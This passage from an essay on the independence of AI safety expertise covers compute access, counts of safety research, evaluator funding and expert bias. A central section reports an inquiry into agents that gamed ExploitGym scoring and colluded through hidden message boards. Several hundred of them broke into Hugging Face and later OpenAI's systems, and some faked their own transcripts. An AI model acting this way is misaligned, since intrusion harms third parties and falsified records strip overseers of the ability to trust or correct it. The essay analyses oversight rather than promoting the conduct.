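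At this scale, a moderate public grant could free Hale from relying on company computing. It would not help her answer her original question of whether one developer's safety training works. That developer sells its model's answers but not the weights, so its query credits could pay for her labels but no other part of the project.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Hale could reply that she doesn't need the developer. If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, as defenders of this argument say, academics can do much of their safety research on those models and learn nearly the same things slightly later. Once she has downloaded a model, no company can change her copy or cut off her access to it, and another group can run her experiment on an identical copy. Many academics already work this way. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models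 were the most used in the papers they collected.

The argument is strongest for properties that language models share. If a lie leaves a trace in the internal activity of four models from four companies, it probably leaves one in a fifth. Researchers also don't always need a huge model. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute also publishes the data and code used to train its OLMo models, so outsiders can study the training as well as the finished models.

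Hardware is one reason the argument fails. The largest models with published sizes have about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so a researcher needs 13 of them just to load the model. NVIDIA's grant allows eight at once. Storing each parameter in half a byte would make the model fit on seven, but that alters the numbers an interpretability researcher wants to study. In Chen and colleagues' data, only about 12% of the 2025 language-processing papers that reported a number of GPUs used more than eight. Most academic groups can therefore query the largest open models on someone else's machines but can't examine them properly.

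Most open-weight models, with exceptions such as OLMo, also come without their training records. A researcher can see that a model refuses dangerous requests but not what in its training caused this. An open model also lacks the other safeguards around a commercial product, such as the filters that check questions and answers and the staff who watch for misuse, so studying it won't reveal flaws in them.

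A delay of a few months matters most when something new goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody could learn what had happened by studying an open model. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions they had agreed on with the company beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

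Most open-weight models also come from companies, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These companies can't take back a copy that Hale has already downloaded, but it will be out of date within a year or two, and any of them can decide not to release another model.

Open models therefore put academics in a fairly good position to refute a claim that superintelligence would be safe, but a poor one to confirm it, as the consensus condition also requires. If a published safety method fails on an open model, Hale can show everyone the failure, and developers who rely on the method will have to answer her. If it works on every open model she tries, she still hasn't tested it on the more capable system that only its developer can run.

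## Who studies whether advanced AI can be made safe, and what do only company staff know?

A developer's own researchers can run the tests that Hale can't. Frontier developers, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all employ people to study how to make AI systems safe. Each published count of this research covers only part of it, and the counts use different definitions of safety, which affects who seems to do most of the work.

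### What counts as safety research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. The count excludes research on correcting models already in use, technical tools for regulators and strengthening society's defences. They went through the three companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They found 80 papers, or about 31 a year.

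Thirty-one of the 80 concerned human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Another 19 were on interpretability, ten on making models behave reliably in unusual situations, and nine on testing for dangerous abilities. The other 11 covered topics such as power-seeking, honesty and models that researchers make deceptive in order to study them. None dealt with the risks that arise when AI systems interact (multi-agent safety) or with limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

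The total depends heavily on the largest category, training on human feedback. This began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and therefore easier to sell, and Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear line separates safety research from capabilities research. The three companies published 49 papers outside that category. The first version of the study also missed relevant papers because of errors in its code.

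Companies may do research that they never publish, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies would gain from each kind of research. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the work would make products more useful. Based on these incentives, they expected companies to keep neglecting research on multi-agent safety, deliberately deceptive models and "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Only two of the 80 papers were about safety by design. Some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence seem to want something close to such proofs.

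*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) covers a wider field, the ethical and societal implications of AI. The researchers compared about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers from companies with at least one AI patent and about 5.3 million from the 100 leading US universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. They identified the papers on responsible AI using a trained classifier, keywords suggested by experts, and Google's Gemini model.

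Of the companies that published AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. Leading companies published less on it than on ordinary AI research, and less than leading universities did, although a few companies matched elite universities. Company papers also covered fewer topics, with less on moral questions and the environment. An analysis of 32 million citations from patents to papers found that company patents rarely cited research on responsible AI, which suggests that commercial development made little use of it.

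The patent result is the weakest of these. A company can adopt a safety method without patenting anything, and patent citations don't record what the company's engineers read. The AI patent data also ends in 2018, before today's chatbots existed.

The findings on papers are more reliable, but they describe companies in general. A bank or a car maker with one AI patent counts as much as Google towards the 34.5%. The study also covers only peer-reviewed work, while frontier developers publish a good deal of research on their own websites. The researchers say Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done substantial work.

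Developers have also taken up subjects that were missing from the 2022–2024 papers. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both running systems to monitor their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has published reviews of both companies' monitoring systems. It also reviews sections of the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. Neither count would include a company risk report, because it isn't a peer-reviewed paper and Delaney and colleagues excluded anything not written up as a paper.

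### A rough division of the field

Both studies leave out nonprofits and governments, so neither can show how safety research is divided among those groups, developers and universities. Universities almost certainly write most of the papers on responsible AI in the broad sense. Industry wrote about a third of all AI papers in Akcigit and colleagues' data, and leading companies published less on responsible AI than on other AI, so industry's share of responsible AI papers was probably below a third.

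The developers' share of technical research on the most capable models must be larger, but these counts don't show by how much. Counting people instead of papers would give companies a larger share, but it would require deciding whether an engineer who trains a chatbot on human ratings is a safety researcher.

The nonprofits are small compared with the developers. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it may soon have many more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes that nonprofit's plan to support more than 20 research fellows a year. Governments contribute through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Paper counts miss much of this work because it appears as reports on the organisations' own websites.

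Universities probably write the most papers on safety, broadly defined, while developers probably have the most people and computing power working on the newest models. Nonprofits and government institutes are the smallest group, but they do much of the outside testing that developers allow.

### What stays inside a company

People outside a developer usually can't see four kinds of evidence:

- **Training data and methods.** These are the records that would show what caused a behaviour.
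- **Unreleased models.** A developer may use a model internally for months, or never sell it at all, so the most dangerous behaviour may occur in a system that the public doesn't know exists.
- **Internal test results.** A company can publish the tests that a model passed and leave out earlier versions that failed.
- **Incident logs.** These are the records of what a model did when something went wrong, including its written reasoning.

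Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing a safety technique can help an attacker defeat it, and that some safety methods also improve a product, so publishing them would help competitors. Outsiders who hold a company's secrets are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

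Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality, openness and reproducibility of research. This is sensible advice for many subjects, but they also expect universities to find it increasingly difficult to examine or reproduce frontier models.

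### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest public example of outsiders using a company's internal evidence is the inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, carried it out during six days at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report appears on Redwood Research's website and as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

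OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found that other agents downloaded software from the same server, and they began leaving one another messages on it.

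Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell.

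Little of this was visible from outside. Hugging Face could see what intruders did to its own servers, and the agents' records support the date it reported for cutting off their access. But it couldn't read the agents' messages to one another or the reasoning behind them. The published safety literature wouldn't have helped much either, since Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety up to July 2024.

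The conclusions the investigators could draw changed as OpenAI gave them more records. They received about 80 transcripts on their first visit, at the end of July, and about 200 more later. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators warned in a draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from these transcripts. They proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and invited them back to work on the existing records.

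On the second visit they tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

It then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. They learned only on this third visit that agents had faked parts of their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained fakes.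 All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but more elaborate ones would have been harder to detect.

The investigators were as competent on the first visit as on the third. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the planned two days, the investigators would have published a much poorer account that left out the faked records, and they could not have known what they had missed.

| Evidence | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators lacked |
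|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board, many of them fragments of files | Some messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Small parts of most transcripts; activity after 13 July |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that block hacking requests | The internal model behind 95% of the agents |
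| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Training | Limited background on the internal model, part of which OpenAI removed from the report | Evidence on how training produced the behaviour |

The investigators also had to rely on AI for most of the analysis, since a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, although some copies of it had joined the attack, and it produced more than a thousand pages. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying but couldn't rule one out. OpenAI had to let them use the model ten times faster by the third visit than on the first, and switch off filters that had got in the way.

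The seven agreed questions did not cover what matters most for judging whether the next model will be safe. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both were outside the inquiry's scope. Shortly before the inquiry, METR had argued that a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

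OpenAI's own staff may not be able to answer every question either. The company deactivated the internal model after the incident and told the investigators that its researchers couldn't query it.

### How far the report was independent

OpenAI used its right to cut non-public information from the report, though it could not cut the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version, and cut details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except where they say so in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is valuable, but readers have to trust the investigators on it.

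They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating the cuts. They stand by their main claims. OpenAI paid them nothing, but this is still a conflict of interest by the medical definition, because METR's work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses.

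Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much OpenAI's influence over *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mattered. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut text, stop giving the investigators free use of its models, or invite no one next time. Another noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first records proved inadequate. Both are right about the facts: OpenAI did more than it had to, and the quality of the report depended on that.

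### How outside evaluators are paid

METR is a third-party evaluator that tests developers' models from outside. It says it runs on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments.

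METR's rule on donations seems to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated set of posts, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers and only up to a limit of less than half its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. She also wrote that the pay at AI companies made it harder to recruit researchers, so companies can limit what an evaluator does even if it refuses their money.

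METR accepts access to models and large amounts of free use from the companies it assesses. It estimates that the Hugging Face inquiry consumed about $400,000 of free model use in six days, nearly ten times the full price of Hale's project. This is a compute grant, but it was worth less than 1% of what METR had raised in the previous six months, so METR could probably have paid for it. It couldn't have bought the transcripts, the removal of the filters or the nine researchers' time, so access ties it to the companies much more strongly than free use does.

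Other reviews have had similar terms. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the rest of the report. This is a considerable improvement on the earlier situation described in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, when METR had only informal trial arrangements with developers and no commitments from them to provide access.

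Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute depend on developers for access to unreleased models but not for their salaries. The institute helps fund METR, so METR would have a conflict of interest in judging the institute's work.

METR refuses company money, but Redwood Research and Apollo Research, another evaluator, set their own terms. METR and Redwood also overlap in staff. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked on the Hugging Face inquiry under contract to METR, which now lists him among its technical staff. A government that took advice from both organisations might be consulting some of the same people.

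From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with the state's law. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the law had the support of AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI. If the developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a financial tie that METR avoids, though the law will give developers less freedom to refuse an audit.

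### Do most qualified people depend on developers?

Most people with general knowledge of machine learning almost certainly do not work for frontier developers. In 2019, 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry, but for employers of every kind. It is harder to tell whether most qualified people depend on developers in some weaker way. At the four elite universities in the Grey Hoodie study, between 36% and 74% of AI professors had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company, depending on what the missing records would show. Professors at less famous universities probably receive less. A small grant from ten years ago is also a poor reason to disregard someone's opinion about whether a proof is valid.

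The claim is close to true for current knowledge of the most capable systems, because the developers control nearly all the evidence. This knowledge is held by company staff, former staff whose knowledge is getting older, and outsiders whom the company has admitted. There are fewer of those outsiders than the evaluators' staff lists suggest. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the most sensitive projects by codename. Most of METR's staff may therefore know little more about a given unreleased model than Hale does.

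Company staff don't know everything about their systems. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI found new weaknesses in the systems the companies use to monitor their agents. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did it at OpenAI. This is good evidence that a few capable outsiders with access can add to what a developer knows, and it weakens the argument that only the people who built a system are qualified to judge it.

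Expertise in judging risk is not concentrated inside AI companies. Most people who judge risk for a living work outside AI, and few have any reason to depend on a developer. Some of the best questions about the Hugging Face inquiry required no knowledge of machine learning. One LessWrong reader asked why the investigation stopped on 13 July when the agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems, and an experienced accident investigator would have asked the same thing.

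Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that no US government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident, Common Dreams reported. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent.

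## Do ties to AI companies change what experts say about the risks?

Much of what governments hear about the most advanced AI systems comes from AI companies' current and former staff, and from researchers who may want to work there. Company-sponsored medical studies tend to favour the sponsor's drug, so it is fairly clear which way to correct for the tie. The direction is less clear in AI, because a company might gain by making its models sound either safe or alarmingly powerful.

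### How a tie could affect an expert's statements

Self-selection could give a developer's staff unusual opinions even if the job never changed anyone's mind. People who think nobody should build superintelligence are unlikely to apply for a job training frontier models, while people who think it is coming soon, and that careful people should build it, may be eager to.

A financial stake might change an expert's opinion or only what she is willing to say. An engineer who owns shares in her company has a reason to doubt that a new law is needed, and she may not notice that this affects her judgment.

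Agreements that limit what staff can say don't change what they think. Confidentiality agreements stop staff from revealing what they know, and non-disparagement agreements stop them from criticising the company.

People pick up assumptions from their colleagues. If everyone on a team expects AI to automate AI research within a few years, a new member may stop treating this as a claim that needs evidence. This can happen to people who own no shares, and in university departments too.

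| Mechanism | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | Recruits already differ from similar researchers on the day they accept the job |
| Financial stake | Opinions shift when shares vest (become the employee's own), jump in value or are sold, and shift more among people who own more |
| Contractual silence | The contracts; different answers from staff when they are anonymous; a burst of criticism after a company releases people from their promises |
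| Shared assumptions | Recruits' opinions drift towards their team's over months, including those of contractors without shares |

Staff may also change their minds because they learn something. Suppose one of Ruth Hale's doctoral students joins a developer believing the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and two years later puts it at 15%. She may have absorbed her colleagues' worries, or she may have read transcripts like those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and reasonably raised her estimate. To find out which, researchers could show the same transcripts to several outsiders and see whether their estimates rose by a similar amount.

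### Surveys that record where experts work

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

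Respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

People often repeat the median without mentioning that the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but no longer control their future. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all", in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of losing control rather than extinction.

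Portfolio's account includes no breakdown by employer. AI Impacts' researchers think staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals where the group found respondents. So even comparing industry with universities would reveal little about people at OpenAI or Anthropic. The answers also date from December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face.

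The people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. AI company staff might also avoid a question about whether their work could end humanity, which would bias the result in a way that is hard to predict.

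Severin Field compared groups by type of work in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear most directly on extreme risk.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
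|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The first two rows suggest that people in industry are slightly less worried than academics, and the last two suggest the opposite, but all four differences are small enough to be due to chance. Field reports that 16.3% of respondents worked in industry, which would be about 18 of 111 people, but every industry average in the table is consistent with answers from 14 people. For a group that size, the difference of 0.3 on the first statement has a margin of error of about 0.7. "Industry" also covers anyone who works on AI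 at any company, and the survey doesn't show whether any respondent worked for a frontier developer.

The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. Most of the safety researchers, of whom there were probably only seven, had come through a fellowship in Cambridge that trains people to work on AI risk. People who apply to such a programme are presumably worried already, so the gap looks like self-selection, though the fellowship may have strengthened their opinions. Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. That could be because ignorance makes people complacent, or because people who aren't worried see no reason to read about those ideas.

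Neither survey compares the staff of frontier developers with other experts, so the closest evidence comes from interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a divide between people at frontier companies and academics over AI that automates AI research. Every interviewee at a frontier company took the possibility seriously and reported regular internal discussions of it. One said that the company's leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and one described scepticism as part of academic culture after decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

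Shared assumptions could explain this pattern on both sides. But the companies also hire people who already expect rapid progress, and their staff see newer models than academics do. Interviewing people once can't separate these explanations.

### Do companies play the risk up or down?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of downplaying how powerful their AI could become, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Companies have a motive to do this, since a frightened public may demand rules that slow them down.

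Other critics suspect that ties to AI companies lead experts to exaggerate the risks. TVW reports sceptics' argument that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's present harms and could lead to rules that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors. Warnings of extinction may also work as advertising. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and the biggest danger is that a few companies will capture and control AI.

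Three public positions from 2026 offer a partial test.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 in an early version to 1,224 in a later one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

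Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. The headline overstates the letter, whose signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the number of signatures to this wording. Signatories did not have to believe that the time to intervene had come, and the letter did not spell out the danger of extinction, so they did not have to endorse any particular view of the risks. He also takes the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified", but his explanation of the wording undermines that inference. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked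 one.

The letter is good evidence that many insiders think progress may soon speed up, but weak evidence of how dangerous they think it is, because they had little to lose by signing once their own chief executives supported it. The signatories are also a self-selected minority of these companies' employees, so the letter can't show what a typical employee thinks.

The number of signatories has since grown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI companies, refers to more than 1,300 "computer scientists" who signed the letter. Many presumably are, but the letter presented them as employees of frontier AI companies, and a reader judging whether scientists agree about AI risk would want to know that.

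Amodei went further in September, writing that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Yet Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, had signed the July letter and written that frontier AI would lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks". So at least one senior employee was willing to sound more worried than his chief executive later did.

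Amodei and Altman do not fit the theory that companies always play down risk. The theory that companies exaggerate it to shut out rivals fits better, at least in part, because a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta has been trying to catch up. But Musk supported the call even though his company was not ahead either. John Schulman, chief scientist of the much smaller Thinking Machines, signed the letter and wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

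A sincere company might also behave much as a cynical one would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows as capability moves further past that level, but by less and less, so a firm already far past it adds little risk by going faster. Each firm may then race because the other is racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

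A firm in such a race could truly fear disaster, keep developing at full speed, and ask a government to slow everyone down. Its public statements would look the same as those of a firm that wanted the government to freeze its rivals. A better test is whether staff sound calmer in private than in public, as they should if companies exaggerate the danger for effect. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers instead soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

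His account is better evidence than an outsider's guess because he had worked at both companies, but it is one person's account. An independent, anonymous survey of staff would be stronger evidence, and internal documents would be stronger still.

### What current and former staff can say

Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that tests its methods for making models safe, stayed at the company and publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence share human goals. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill also spoke out while still employed.

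OpenAI used to restrict what its former staff could say. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which was part of the pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, refused. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

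Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week of the report, the company told former staff that it would not do so and released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Some people had presumably kept quiet until then because they feared losing their equity.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks. Six signed anonymously. If contracts had been keeping staff quiet, we would expect a burst of criticism soon after a company lifted its restrictions, although press attention may also have encouraged the signatories.

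People can hold back their views even when no contract requires it. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He seems to have held back out of loyalty or tact. Removing non-disparagement terms would not affect this kind of restraint, and nobody can count the opinions that people don't voice publicly because of it.

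Coxon gave up money by resigning before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. This makes it unlikely that he was protecting a financial stake, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is accurate. He had spent three years among colleagues who, by his account, believed that AI could kill everyone by 2030, so shared assumptions may have shaped his opinion even if money didn't.

Other people who have worked at OpenAI disagree with one another. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led model safety research there, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that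 the doomsday claims can't be proved or disproved. Since both worked at OpenAI, that experience alone can't explain their disagreement.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives an example of what people with shared assumptions might miss. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, could easily imagine an AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a virus needs the right parts, order, temperature and environment, and that the attempt would probably fail. Larsen was assuming an AI far more intelligent than today's, so Xing's reply doesn't refute him, but it raises a practical problem that people who mostly talk to other AI researchers may overlook.

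The law protects only some of this speech. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model is generally legal, as the 13 employees pointed out in 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to punish employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act.

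Coxon worked on the first stage of model training and posted his warning publicly on X. If he had posted it while still employed, the California act would probably not have covered either his job or his post. Hubinger might hold a qualifying job, but the act would not cover his post either. The act makes it safer to inform a regulator, who might keep the information confidential, but adds little protection for an expert who wants to inform the public.

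Former staff are often the only people who can describe a company's internal discussions without needing its approval for each statement, whether or not they should count as independent.

### The economists at Google and Anthropic

AI companies are also hiring people whose opinions on AI's economic effects lawmakers already take seriously. Between May and July 2026, Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago joined Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia joined Anthropic, all on leave from their universities. Tiku reported that all three had already published research on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI. If their future work is optimistic, the companies may therefore have chosen them for opinions they already held.

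Critics worry more about what the economists will leave unsaid. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, said few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust. She expects the recruits to push for the release of more data, and credits Anthropic with already sharing data on how people use its models. But she thinks the public will lose something if the recruits can't speak freely. Brad Carson, whose political fund has Anthropic among its backers, compared the economists to climate researchers at Exxon, who could not expect to write whatever they wanted.

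The companies reply that they supply evidence society needs. A Google spokesperson said decision makers need more research and data to respond to what is happening. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company's research gives the world better data, even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, argued that publishing quickly gives policymakers and business leaders findings while they can still act on them.

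These replies rebut the claim that companies hide everything, which few critics make, but they don't address the worry that companies publish selectively. In July Google published a report that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. The report may be right, but readers can't tell whether Google would have published the opposite finding as promptly. The record of social media companies is discouraging, since former employees have alleged, or leaked evidence, that those companies kept research on harm to users private.

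Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, said records of what workers ask ChatGPT don't show whether an employer is about to replace them, but watching a company redesign its work to eliminate their jobs would. She also thinks AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is automated, and so neglect other effects, such as worse jobs. If she is right, a company could publish all its results and still mislead people through its choice of what to measure.

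The three economists joined too recently for their work to provide a test of any of this. Once they have published more, a before-and-after comparison like the one Akcigit and colleagues made could provide one.

The prospect of such a job may affect people who never take one. Stephen Casper, who argued for giving auditors deeper access to models and is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said most people on his former floor at MIT had "some potential idea" of a future in which they work for Anthropic. He thinks this narrows the research they do and the policies they recommend. A search for salaries, shares or grants would not find this tie, because it is only a hope of future work.

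Casper declared in May that he would never work for a large technology company. He said a friend who works on Capitol Hill told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation, so his declaration may lose him influence as well as money. He would still accept funding from AI companies through a third party, because federal support for science has become uncertain.

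## Who could count as an independent expert on superintelligence safety?

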